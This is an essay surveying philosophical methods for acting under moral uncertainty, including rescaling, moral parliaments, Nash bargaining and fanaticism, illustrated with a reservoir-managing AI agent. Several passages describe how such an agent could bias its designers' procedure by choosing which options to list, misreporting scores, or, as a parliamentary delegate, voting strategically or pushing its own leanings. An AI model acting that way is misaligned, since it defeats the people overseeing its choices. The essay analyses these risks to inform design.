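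The dump option shows that, on the reward's own scale, the gap between keep and divert is small compared with what can go wrong. A defender of rescaling could point to this information, but it is true whether or not dumping is possible today. If the valve for dumping the water jammed, an agent that rescaled the available options would switch from diverting the water to sharing it, even though it was never going to use the valve.

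### Splitting an option

Rules that depend on averages or on counting options have a related problem. MacAskill and colleagues use a trolley problem in which a runaway train will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking the switch first, then pushing the man, then doing nothing. She has 30% credence in each of two Kantian theories, which both rank doing nothing first. One ranks the other two options equally, and the other ranks flicking the switch above pushing the man.

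The Borda totals are 50 for flicking the switch, 40 for doing nothing and −90 for pushing the man. Suppose she can flick the switch to the left or to the right, with the same effect. If these count as two options, each scores 50, but doing nothing rises to 60 and wins. It would be absurd for five lives to depend on how the options are counted. Variance normalisation has the same defect. In another example, two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options, and splitting one option in two changes the variances to 59.2 and 66.2.

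Their solution is a measure, which assigns each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. Splitting an option also splits its size. If each of the three original options has size ⅓, the two ways of flicking the switch might have size ⅙ each. An option's Borda score becomes the total size of the options below it minus the total size of the options above it, so the split no longer changes the result. For variance normalisation, the agent weights each option by its size when calculating the mean and variance. A measure also works with infinitely many options, and some theories with no best or worst option still have a finite variance.

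This solves the problem of splitting, but it leaves open how large each option should be, and those sizes can determine which option wins. If "dump" is small enough, it will hardly affect the variance. In the reservoir example, if the other three options are equal in size, "share" beats "divert" only when "dump" has less than about 0.54% of the total. Range normalisation ignores sizes, so making "dump" tiny would not help "share" under that method.

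### One decision or many

So far the agent has rescaled each theory over the options in a single decision, which is a "narrow" method in Sen's terminology. A "broad" method rescales over all the decisions the agent might face and then uses the same rates in each of them.

When there are only two options, narrow methods erase the size of the gap between them on each theory. Range normalisation always scores the better option 1 and the worse 0, and variance normalisation scores them 1 and −1. When two theories disagree, the one with the larger weight therefore always determines the choice, and equal weights always produce a tie. If the reservoir agent could only keep or divert the water, and its reward had a weight of 0.51, keeping the water would win by 0.51 to 0.49 under range normalisation, whether diverting it protected ten life-years or 10,000.

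A narrow method can also go round in a circle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give an example with three theories:

| Credence | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | C, B, A |
| 0.3 | A, C, B |
| 0.3 | B, A, C |

When offered two options at a time, the agent picks B over A with 0.7 of its credence in favour, C over B with 0.7, and A over C with 0.6. Every narrow method of this type makes the same choices, because with two options they all pick the one with more credence behind it.

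MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless lean towards narrow methods, though they say they are not confident. One practical reason is that an agent can usually list its available options, but nobody knows where an option ranks among everything anyone could conceivably do. They accept that narrow methods violate "Contraction Consistency", the condition that removing options the agent would not have chosen should not change its choice.

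MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a manager choosing among three job applicants. He has 30% credence in a view that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in one that ranks them C, A, B. The Borda rule selects C. If A withdraws, it selects B, by 60% to 40%. They think a reader who finds this change unacceptable could reasonably prefer a broad method.

Two of the three, MacAskill and Ord, take the other side in their paper with Cotton-Barratt. They argue that telling a lie may be a minor matter for a utilitarian but a grave one for a Kantian, and that a method should allow for this difference. They concede that broad methods are hard to use, but say they aim to describe what it would be correct to do, not necessarily a procedure that anyone can follow.

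Narrow methods can be defended on the grounds that theories without a common unit have no relative stakes to distort. This answers the complaint about lying, which depends on comparing one theory with another, but not the complaint about the two-option choice. On the life-years measure alone, protecting 10,000 life-years matters more than protecting ten, and an interval scale is enough to establish that. A narrow method discards this information, which each valuation contains on its own. MacAskill and colleagues reject the Borda rule for the same fault.

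A broad method rescales by the average range across all the agent's choices, so the valuation with more at stake in a given choice would still prevail. Suppose that on 99 days out of 100 the reservoir agent's only choice is between delivering on time and releasing a little water for the town, which loses 50 points and protects 0.1 life-years. On the remaining day there is a drought, and the agent faces the original choice between keep, share and divert. The average range is 50.5 for the reward and 0.199 for the life-years, so a life-year is worth about 254 points. The agent should deliver on time on ordinary days, since 0.1 life-years is worth only 25 points, and divert all the water in the drought.

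The rate still depends on how often the designers expect droughts. If they expected one every other day, a life-year would be worth about 15 points, and the agent should share the water. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the decision-maker's "fundamental prior", its degrees of belief before any evidence, so that the rate does not change as the agent learns. It is far from clear what a trained system's fundamental prior would be, and someone would probably have to choose it.

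### Conditions on a rescaling rule

Another way to choose a rule is to list conditions that it should meet. Stuart Armstrong does this in *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, for rules that rescale each utility function separately and then add them up. He applies the conditions to complete strategies, which specify what the agent will do after anything it might observe. Four of them distinguish between the rules:

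- Utility reflection: turning a valuation upside down also turns its rescaled version upside down, with no other change.
- Cloning indifference: two strategies that have equal value on every valuation count as one.
- Weak irrelevance: if it makes no difference to any valuation which of two things the agent observes, ruling out one of them does not change the result.
- Strong irrelevance: the same holds when the agent might also observe some third thing.

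| What the rule makes equal | Utility reflection | Cloning indifference | Weak irrelevance | Strong irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Meets | Meets | Meets | Meets |
| Best option minus the mean | Fails | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Mean minus the worst option | Fails | Fails | Meets | Meets |
| Average gap between pairs | Meets | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Variance | Meets | Fails | Meets | Fails |

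The reservoir agent can illustrate the conditions about irrelevance. Before acting, it learns whether the day's log number is odd or even, which are equally likely. Nothing of value depends on the number, but the agent can now adopt plans such as "share if odd, divert if even", so it has nine strategies instead of three. The added strategies halve the variance of both valuations, so variance normalisation leaves the rate at 10.5 points per life-year. Mean-difference normalisation moves the rate from 10 to about 10.3.

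Range normalisation is the crudest of the rules, but surprisingly it meets all four conditions in the table. Using a measure over options weakens the case for cloning indifference as a separate condition, but variance normalisation still fails strong irrelevance. None of the four conditions prevents dump from changing the winner, because dump is not a copy of another option and has nothing to do with irrelevant observations. Independence of irrelevant alternatives would prevent this, but it conflicts with another of Armstrong's conditions, that the labels of the strategies should not matter.

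Armstrong also mentions ignoring options that are worse than some other option on every valuation. This would remove dump and make share the winner again. But suppose the agent could burst a main to flood the town's cisterns, which would score −900 points and protect 10.1 life-years. That option is slightly better than divert on one valuation, so it would not be removed, and it would make divert the winner just as dump did.

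### When the agent supplies the options and scores

Someone who understands these effects could exploit them. In the example of the job applicants, if the ranking A, B, C were recorded as B, A, C, the winner would be B instead of C, the applicant that ranking puts last. The Borda rule is notorious among voting theorists for rewarding such misreporting. MacAskill and colleagues think it does not matter here, because theories are not agents and cannot conceal their rankings, and a decision-maker who misstates one of her theories deceives only herself.

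This reply seems right for a person thinking through her own moral doubts. MacAskill and colleagues do not discuss combining an AI agent's own valuation with others, so extending the reply to that case is an inference. It still works if the designers list the options themselves and read the scores directly from a reward function they wrote, since the agent then reports nothing. It looks much weaker if the agent proposes the options and estimates their scores, and the designers' procedure then combines them. Even without intending to deceive, the agent could learn to supply lists and estimates that biased the result if training reinforced whatever led to more reward.

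The list of options is the easier thing to manipulate. An agent that left out dump would get share, worth 80 points of reward, instead of divert, worth nothing. It could do better still by adding an option that is terrible for the town but ordinary in terms of reward, such as cutting off the town's existing supply:

| Option | Reward | Life-years | Total after range normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
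| Keep | 100 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Share | 80 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Divert | 0 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Cut off | 50 | −90 | 0.25 |

Now Keep wins, as it does under variance normalisation. Every number in the table could be accurate, so checking the agent's scores might reveal no errors. A reader commenting on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* similarly worries that someone could rig a comparison of moral theories by including impossible outcomes that only one theory rates as extremely good or bad.

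The agent gains less by reporting false scores when the list of options is fixed. With only keep, share and divert available, no false rewards can make keep win outright under range or variance normalisation, and the agent can achieve a tie at most. The Borda rule is easier to manipulate. If dump is also on the list, the agent can get its favourite option, keep, by pretending to prefer dumping the water to sharing it. When it reports the order keep, dump, share, divert, keep scores 1, share and divert score 0, and dump scores −1.

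If the designers fixed the exchange rate in advance, a broad method would stop the agent from changing it by adding to the day's list. But narrow methods protect against exaggeration, because multiplying every reported reward by ten has no effect if the procedure rescales the rewards afterwards. Under a broad method with a fixed rate of 10 points per life-year, the same exaggeration would raise the total for keep from 100 to 1,000, against 860 for share, and the agent would keep to the schedule. Designers who fix the rate therefore also need to get the scores from a source the agent does not control.

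## Moral parliaments and bargaining between theories

Rescaling valuations and adding them up always means choosing an exchange rate between them. But people often reach agreements without one, as when a buyer and a seller settle on a price without deciding whose gain matters more. Some philosophers have therefore suggested that a morally uncertain agent should act on the bargain that representatives of its moral theories would reach.

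Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, described an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and the agent does whatever the parliament decides. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of her income to research on existential risks, such as human extinction. The few utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other matters to secure that donation. Bostrom, who was working on the idea with Toby Ord, called it a kind of metaphor and did not think it was exactly correct.

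### How the parliament decides

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give a fuller version:

1. Each theory gets seats in proportion to the agent's credence in it. In a parliament of 100, a theory with credence 0.3 has 30 delegates.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options or agree to support a compromise.
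3. Each delegate casts one vote on each motion.
4. The delegates believe that a lottery will settle the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Newberry and Ord call this "proportional chances voting".
5. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

The delegates' false belief prevents a majority from ignoring the other delegates. Suppose that, in the reservoir example, 55 delegates represent a theory about health, which values life-years, and 45 represent a theory about promises, which values the reward points. If the delegates knew that the most votes would win, the health delegates could vote to divert all the water and would have no reason to negotiate.

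If the delegates expect a lottery, they must allow for a 45% chance that the agent will keep to the schedule. Without a deal, the health delegates expect 5.5 life-years on average and the promise delegates expect 45 points. Sharing the water offers 6 life-years and 80 points, which is better for both groups, so all 100 delegates should vote for it. The agent then shares the water without running a lottery that might have selected an option with little support.

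Newberry and Ord also apply the parliament to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in one that forbids eating pork. My Favourite Theory selects the pie. My Favourite Option selects the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

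Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the example doesn't include enough detail to prove this. A deal on linguine seems at least as likely, since it is the second choice of the 40 human-welfare delegates and only ten delegates seriously object to it. The parliament is a family of procedures, and its verdict can depend on details that nobody has specified. They concede that specifying it fully may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government.

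### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make the idea precise by leaving out the voting and treating theories only as bargainers. They use a formula from the mathematician John Nash, adapted to allow for unequal credences. The agent chooses the option, or the lottery over options, that maximises

N(A) = [CW₁(A) − CW₁(d)]^C(T₁) × [CW₂(A) − CW₂(d)]^C(T₂) × …

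Here d is the disagreement point, the outcome if the bargainers fail to agree. Each bracket is a theory's gain from the agreement, raised to the power of the agent's credence in that theory. An option qualifies only if it is at least as good as d according to every theory.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, set out the four conditions from which Nash derived the formula for bargainers with equal power:

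- Scale invariance: multiplying one bargainer's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, makes no difference.
- Pareto optimality: no available alternative is better for one bargainer and at least as good for all the others.
- Symmetry: bargainers in identical positions do equally well.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that would not have been chosen makes no difference.

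The units of reward don't affect the decision. If the reservoir agent counts its reward in hundreds of points, every gain becomes a hundredth as large. With a credence of one half, this divides the product for every option by √100, or 10, so the same option still has the highest product. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect either, because it raises the disagreement point by the same amount and cancels out. When the agent added its two valuations together instead, counting reward in hundreds of points switched the decision from keep to divert.

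The formula also avoids the problem that Sophie had with My Favourite Theory, where splitting utilitarianism into two versions changed what she should do. If both versions gain x and each has credence 0.3, together they contribute x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6, the same as a single theory with credence 0.6.

### What happens if there is no agreement

In an ordinary negotiation, there is usually a fact about what will happen if the talks fail, such as a strike continuing or a house staying unsold. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that there is no obvious fact about this outcome, called the disagreement point, for moral theories, because they bargain only metaphorically. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest picking a disagreement point that makes the method give satisfactory results.

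They consider several candidates for the disagreement point. The "random dictator" point is a lottery that selects one theory for the agent to follow, with each theory's chance equal to the agent's credence in it. The "anti-utopia" point gives each theory the score of its worst option. The disagreement point could also be doing nothing, or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

In the reservoir example, the random dictator point is a coin toss between keep and divert, worth 50 points and 5 life-years on average. Suppose the agent shares the water with probability q and diverts it otherwise. The expected reward is 80q and the expected number of life-years is 10 − 4q. Since the credences are equal, the agent should maximise

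(80q − 50) × (5 − 4q)

which is highest when q is 15/16. The gains are then 25 points and 1.25 life-years, and their product is 31.25. Sharing for certain gives gains of 30 points and 1 life-year, with a product of 30. Lotteries between keep and share do worse. The solution is therefore to share with probability 15/16 and divert with probability 1/16.

Other disagreement points lead to very different results. The last column of the table gives the exchange rate at which the solution would also have the highest weighted sum. With equal credences, this rate is the gain in reward divided by the gain in life-years.

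| If there is no agreement | Reward and life-years | Solution | Implied points per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin between keep and divert | 50 and 5 | Share 15/16, divert 1/16 | 20 |
| Keep | 100 and 0 | Keep | None |
| Dump | −900 and −1 | Divert | About 82 |
| Lowest score on each valuation, ignoring dump | 0 and 0 | Share | About 13 |

If the agent will keep to the schedule unless the theories agree, the theory about promises already has its best outcome and cannot gain from a deal. If the agent will dump the water instead, that theory loses 900 points even compared with diverting it, so it will accept a worse deal to avoid that outcome. Bargaining doesn't require anyone to say how many points a life-year is worth, but the choice of disagreement point now determines the result, as the exchange rate did before.

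Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option that is worse than an available alternative on one theory and no better on the others. In their example, a grant-maker called Abdullah is deciding between cash transfers to the poor, leaflets promoting veganism and an attempt to eradicate a disease. A fourth applicant then proposes injecting rats with randomly chosen chemicals in the hope of curing migraine. Cash transfers are better than this on both of the theories that Abdullah takes seriously, so the application should not affect his decision between the other three, but it could if it lowered the anti-utopia point. The last row of the table follows their rule, and share wins whether or not dumping is possible.

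As with rescaling, this test does not exclude the option of bursting a main, which scores −900 points and protects 10.1 life-years. That option lowers the worst score for reward to −900 and changes the solution from share to divert. The random dictator point does not help, and the solution is again divert, because bursting the main would be the choice if only the theory about health counted. A theory can evidently gain bargaining power when its best option is terrible according to the others.

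### Compromises and lotteries

Newberry and Ord argue that a parliament can find compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness would miss. In the reservoir example, suppose sharing is impossible but the agent can release a trickle of water to the town, earning 45 points and protecting 4.5 life-years. No exchange rate between points and life-years would make this the best option. Its total is always less than the average of the totals for keep and divert, so at least one of them must have a higher total. Yet if the best option under each theory is barely tolerable under the other, the trickle may seem a sensible compromise.

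But a coin toss between keep and divert is worth 50 points and 5 life-years on average, which is better than the trickle on both theories. Delegates who judge lotteries by their expected choiceworthiness would therefore prefer the coin toss. The Nash solution rules out the trickle for the same reason when lotteries are available, and delegates who expected proportional chances voting would presumably reject it too. Only delegates with a further aversion to risk would choose the trickle.

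Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a similar problem with philanthropy. In their example, James has a fixed sum to give away and is torn between a theory that favours relieving poverty and one that favours animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money. The Nash solution can support a split even if every pound does as much good as the last. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would then support one only if both causes were equally good in expectation. But if James has equal credence in the two theories, the Nash solution also treats tossing a coin and giving everything to the winner as just as good as splitting the money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be equally happy with the coin, so the method does not really capture their reasons for splitting it.

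The results also depend on which decisions are grouped together. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund homeless people or work to reduce the risk of extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt score the combinations as follows:

| Combination | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
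|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over both decisions together, each can prevail on the one where it has more at stake. The agent lets two die and reduces extinction risk, which scores 9 on both theories. If they bargain over each decision separately, neither has anything to trade, and the solution is to toss a coin each time, which scores 0 on average on both theories. Bargaining over everything at once would be best, but nobody can list all the decisions they will ever make. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense about when to convene the parliament, which is practical but makes the outcome depend on which decisions someone chooses to group together.

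In a 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to maximising expected choiceworthiness with suitable rescaling. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which is better.

### Dividing resources between theories

If an agent is deciding how to use something divisible, such as money or time, it can assign a share to each moral theory and use that share as the theory recommends. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers a banker who plans to donate most of her earnings. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. Lloyd thinks the banker should split her donations 60–40 between the two causes.

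Most other methods don't recommend this. Suppose that each theory considers a dollar given to its preferred cause five times as valuable as a dollar given to the other. If the banker gives h% of the money to global health, the expected choiceworthiness is

0.6 × (100 + 4h) + 0.4 × (500 − 4h) = 260 + 0.8h

She should therefore give everything to global health. The Nash solution does support a 60–40 split if each theory values every extra dollar equally and judges gambles by the average amount given. But suppose the theory that favors health is risk-averse, valuing a share of h percent at √(h/100), and the disagreement point is the random dictator lottery. The health charities then get only about half the money, because according to that theory a smaller guaranteed share is better than the risk of getting nothing. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to gambles should reduce its share.

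On Lloyd's account, each theory has an imaginary agent who owns a share of the decision-maker's resources in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in that theory. These agents can spend what they own or trade with each other. For example, Kathleen has to choose a career and decide where to donate. One of her theories implies that the world most needs more climate researchers, and the other that it most needs donations to global health. The health agent could trade some of Kathleen's working hours to the climate agent for money. Kathleen would then spend more of her career on climate research and donate only to global health. Lloyd replaces the Nash solution with Position Maximin so that the bargaining can include theories that violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

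Kaczmarek and colleagues defend a similar "moral marketplace", which keeps the Nash solution but sets the disagreement point, the outcome if bargaining fails, as a division of resources in proportion to credence in each theory. Plant (2022) had already suggested in *Wheeling and dealing* that theories be given resources in this proportion and allowed to bargain.

Trade is essential to these proposals because dividing the resources can waste them. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine that Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which favours funding fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which favours funding contraception. If she gives half her money to each cause, the effects cancel out and the result scores 0 on both theories. Suppose that spending all the money on malaria bed nets would score 3 on both. Each theory's representative would rather fund its own cause whatever the other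 does, but both are better off if they agree to buy bed nets. Bed nets give a Nash product of 3 × 3 = 9, and no other use of the money gives a higher one.

One objection is that a theory's agent might spend its share on something harmful according to another theory. Lloyd replies that the second theory's agent can offer a payment to prevent this, which the first agent would give up by going ahead. This only works if the second agent has enough to offer, and an agent whose theory has very little credence will have few resources.

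Choosing between indivisible options is harder. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path. You have 10% credence in a theory that favours pushing him and 90% in one that forbids it. A rule that divides resources gives no answer here, because the choice can't be divided. Kaczmarek and colleagues think you should not push George, and that a theory of moral uncertainty should be able to explain why.

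For indivisible choices, Lloyd proposes giving each theory a fair chance of winning a lottery that decides what to do. Without trade, George would have a one-in-ten chance of being pushed. The theory that forbids pushing him could bargain with the other to remove that chance, but only if it had something to offer in another decision. The Nash solution, applied to these two options with the anti-utopia point, gives the same one-in-ten chance.

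In the reservoir example, the outcome depends on whether the water can be divided. If sharing means sending half the water to customers and half to the town, and the agent can do this, a proportional division leads directly to sharing. No other option is better on both valuations, so there is no reason to trade. If the valve can only send all the water one way or the other, the agent has to toss a coin. The designers would also have to decide what to divide between the theories. Equal shares of the water, of the money it earns, and of the days on which each theory determines the agent's choice could all lead to different results.

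Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has built a Moral Parliament Tool for philanthropic decisions. Users choose the worldviews in the parliament, the number of delegates for each and the rule for dividing a budget between projects. This makes it easy to check whether a recommendation depends on the rule. But budget shares don't determine whether to push George, and treating them as probabilities would bring back the lottery.

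### AI systems as delegates

In a thought experiment, we can assume that the delegates are honest, skilful and faithful to their theories. If AI systems filled the seats, as the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks suggested in 2023, someone would have to make sure they had these qualities. The idea is attractive because language models could argue for many theories at once, propose options that their designers had missed and record their reasons for people to check.

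But a language model told to represent a theory as its delegate might represent its own leanings instead. Trhlik and colleagues found that language models' rankings of outcomes can shift with the task, so the rankings might also shift when the models negotiate in a parliament. If all the delegates are copies of one model, they may also share its biases, which would make a unanimous vote weaker evidence of a good compromise than it appears. Using different models would reduce this problem, but the theory with the most skilful negotiator might then do better than its credence warrants.

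Newberry and Ord's delegates wrongly expect a lottery to decide the vote, and this belief is even harder to reproduce with language models. Newberry and Ord say that members of a real parliament would notice the deception over time, but that we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't. We can't do this with a language model, because its training data may have included a description of the procedure. A delegate from the largest party might then realise that it could ignore everyone else.

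The deception can also deprive a minority of what it bargained for. Suppose 30 delegates represent the theory about promises and 70 the theory about health, and they agree on the Nash solution with the random dictator point. About 49 votes go to share and 51 to divert. In a real lottery, the promise theory could expect about 39 points, compared with 30 without an agreement, but under the actual rule divert wins and the promise theory gets nothing.

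Designers could run the lottery honestly and accept that it will sometimes select an unpopular option. They could also skip the negotiation and calculate the Nash solution from scores that people have checked. This would remove any advantage from skilful bargaining, but delegates could no longer come up with new options. Misreporting would still be a danger if the AI systems supplied the scores. Newberry and Ord stipulate that delegates don't vote strategically, but designers can't stipulate this for real AI delegates, just as they can't stipulate the delegates' ignorance.

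### Should the agent's own valuation have seats?

Seats in a moral parliament represent credence, so an AI agent's valuation should get seats only if it is a serious hypothesis about what is valuable. The reservoir agent's reward function is not such a hypothesis. If it is based on a principle about promises, the seats should go to that principle, and its delegates need not accept the values the reward function assigns.

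If the reward is instead an estimate of how well customers are served, the delegates can use it as evidence. If the agent has interests of its own, delegates for a theory on which those interests matter can represent them alongside everyone else's, with seats in proportion to how likely that theory is to be true. Reserving seats for the agent itself would confuse the probability of a theory with how much consideration an individual is owed.

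The effect of mistakenly giving the reward a few seats depends on the disagreement point. With 10% of the credence and the random dictator point, the solution would be to share the water with a probability of about 14% and divert it otherwise, whereas the life-years measure alone would always divert it. But if the agent will keep to the schedule when there is no agreement, even 1% of the credence gives the reward a veto, because every other option scores lower on it than keeping to the schedule. This would be a natural disagreement point to choose for a system that carries on as trained unless something stops it.

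## When one valuation's stakes swamp the rest

Rescaling and bargaining let an agent decide without a true exchange rate between valuations. If the agent had such a rate, it could maximise expected choiceworthiness directly. But one theory might then determine almost every decision, even if the agent had very little credence in it, because that theory implied far higher stakes than the others.

### Average and total utilitarianism

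Hedden, in *Does MITE Make Right?*, considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. If average happiness is now x, the policy raises total happiness by 24 billion × x/2 − 6 billion × x = 6 billion x and lowers the average by x/2. If we match the two theories' units in a one-person world, the gain according to total utilitarianism is 12 billion times the loss according to average utilitarianism. Maximising expected choiceworthiness therefore favours the policy unless the agent's credence in average utilitarianism is above about 99.99999999%, which Hedden says "seems crazy".

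We could instead multiply average utilitarianism's numbers by 6 billion, so that one more unit of happiness for everyone alive today counts equally on both theories. The threshold then looks more reasonable for Hedden's policy, but not for every policy that halves average happiness.

| New population | Gain on the total view (billions of x) | Loss on the average view (billions of x) | Credence in the average view needed to reject the policy |
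|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | 0.5 | 3 | 14% |
| 24 billion | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| 6 trillion | 2,994 | 3 | 99.9% |

Hedden accepts that total utilitarianism should count for more as the population grows. He objects that changing the units only moves the point at which total utilitarianism starts to swamp its rival, and that neither theory determines where that point should be. Partly for this reason, *Does MITE Make Right?* (2016) concludes that the search for a theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty is "doomed to failure".

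### Insurance or mugging

Swamping can also occur when there is a good case for a particular unit. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) compares the total view with a view on which only people who already exist matter. The two views can agree about the value of making an existing person better off, which gives them a common unit.

Suppose humanity will last another million years, with 7 billion new people each century. The present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being. The sacrifice loses as much well-being as 7 million lives contain. On the total view, it also saves an expected 700 million future lives, so the net gain is 99 times the loss. The agent should therefore make the sacrifice if its credence in the total view is more than about 1% of its credence in the other view.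 For a project to settle 100,000 planets, Greaves and Ord estimate that a ratio of one in 100 million would be enough.

Greaves and Ord are inclined to accept results like these, with reservations. They compare accepting them to buying home insurance, which is worthwhile even if the chance of ever making a claim is well under 1%. They contrast this with Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises any finite reward, however large, in exchange for a wallet. Expected utility theory seems to recommend handing over the wallet, which suggests that the theory goes wrong when probabilities are extremely low and stakes extremely high.

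Greaves and Ord think the extinction and settlement cases are more like insurance, because an honest enquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total view or a close relative of it. But maximising expected choiceworthiness also implies that a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living can be better than any flourishing population, even if the agent has almost no credence in the total view. (Credence in related theories can raise the level of well-being these lives need.) Greaves and Ord say this implication is closer to Pascal's mugging and may justify a limited change to the rule. They also say it would not be unreasonable to reject the rule altogether because of the more realistic cases.

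The comparison with insurance weakens Hedden's objection, because hardly anyone who has studied population ethics would be 99.99999999% sure of the average view. But a homeowner knows roughly what the house is worth, whereas the size of the possible loss in Hedden's example depends on an exchange rate that could change by a factor of 6 billion without contradicting either theory.

### The firefighting robot

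Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, give the example of a robot in a burning building that has time to attend to only one of two rooms before the firefighters arrive. Someone has collapsed in the room on the right, and there is a 50% chance that four residents are still in the room on the left. The robot has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in a deontological theory on which it has a very strong duty to save a person it can see is about to die.

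| Option | Utilitarianism (99%) | Deontology (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, even though it has nearly all its credence in the utilitarian theory, which favors the other option. The options differ by 9,000 on the deontological theory and by 1 on the utilitarian one, so the deontological theory determines the choice whenever the robot's credence in it is above 1/9,001, or about 0.011%.

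Whether this is a mistake depends on what the credences mean. Szabo and colleagues define a theory's credence as the extent to which a society supports it. On that definition, 1% of the public overrules the other 99%, so people might understandably not trust the robot. If credence is instead the probability that a theory is true, the robot's choice is easier to defend. The utilitarian scores match the expected number of deaths in the room the robot neglects, so if the two theories share a scale, the deontological score for going left is as bad as 10,000 deaths. A 1% chance of doing something that bad would be a good reason for caution. Whether such an extreme theory deserves 1% credence is more doubtful.

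### A formal definition

Szabo and colleagues offer the first formal definition of fanaticism. They call a group of theories "dominant" if two conditions hold:

- The agent would rank the options in the same way if it considered only those theories.
- It would rank them differently if it considered only the others.

For a number k between 0 and 0.5, a decision rule is "k-fanatical" if, for any starting set of theories and options, someone could add theories with a total credence of at most k that would be dominant. Szabo and colleagues call a rule "Pascalian" if it is k-fanatical for every such k, however small, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God.

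Maximising expected choiceworthiness is provably Pascalian, meaning that a theory with very low credence can determine the agent's ranking if its stakes are high enough. The proof adds a theory with credence k that ranks the options differently from the original theories and separates each option from the next by m/k units. Multiplying by k turns each gap into m. If m is larger than any difference between the options' totals on the original theories, the agent's ranking will match the new theory's exactly.

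In the reservoir example, suppose that a life-year is worth 10 points. With equal weights, the totals are 50 for keep, 70 for share, 50 for divert and −455 for dump, so the largest difference is 525. Now add a theory with 0.1% credence on which dumping the water is best and each option is 600,000 points better than the next. After weighting, each gap is 600 points, which is more than 525, so the agent dumps the water.

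The proof uses only finite numbers, so banning infinite values would not help. But it shows only that a dominant theory could exist, not that anyone should give it a credence of k. An agent could reasonably have less credence in a theory the more extreme its stakes, and if the credence fell fast enough, the theory would not dominate. This answer works for the theory about dumping water but not for total utilitarianism, whose stakes are high because of the number of people affected and not because anyone has exaggerated its units.

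### Trimmed means and medians

Szabo and colleagues propose two alternatives that adapt statistical methods for handling outliers. For each option, the "k-trimmed highest mean" sorts the theories by the score they give it, drops the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring theories, up to a total credence of k at each end, and averages the remaining scores. With k at 10%, it drops the robot's deontological theory for both options, and the robot goes left. The rule is not fanatical for theories with a total credence of up to k, but it is fanatical above that level. The "highest median" compares the options' credence-weighted median scores and is not fanatical at any level below 50%.

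Under both rules, large stakes can have no effect on the decision. If a theory has more than half the agent's credence, its score is always the median and no other theory affects the result, as Szabo and colleagues acknowledge. Kate, who has 20% credence in Peter Singer's view about extreme poverty, would give that view no weight. An agent with 5% credence in the total view would refuse the small sacrifice to reduce the risk of extinction under either the median rule or a 10% trim. It would make the sacrifice if it maximised expected choiceworthiness, since 0.05 × 99 is more than 0.95.

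The median rule can even fail to favor an option that is better on one theory and worse on none. Suppose a farmer has 60% credence in a theory on which only human welfare matters and 40% in one on which hens matter too. Two barns cost the same and are equally good for people, but one is much worse for the hens. Their median scores are equal, so the rule permits either. Using expected choiceworthiness to break ties would solve this case, but if the barn that is better for the hens cost a penny more, there would be no tie and the median rule would favor the other barn.

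With trimming, a small increase in credence can also take a theory with extreme stakes from having no influence to deciding the choice. If the robot's credence in deontology is exactly 10%, a 10% trim removes the theory and the robot goes left. At 10.1%, the theory keeps its full weight and the robot goes right.

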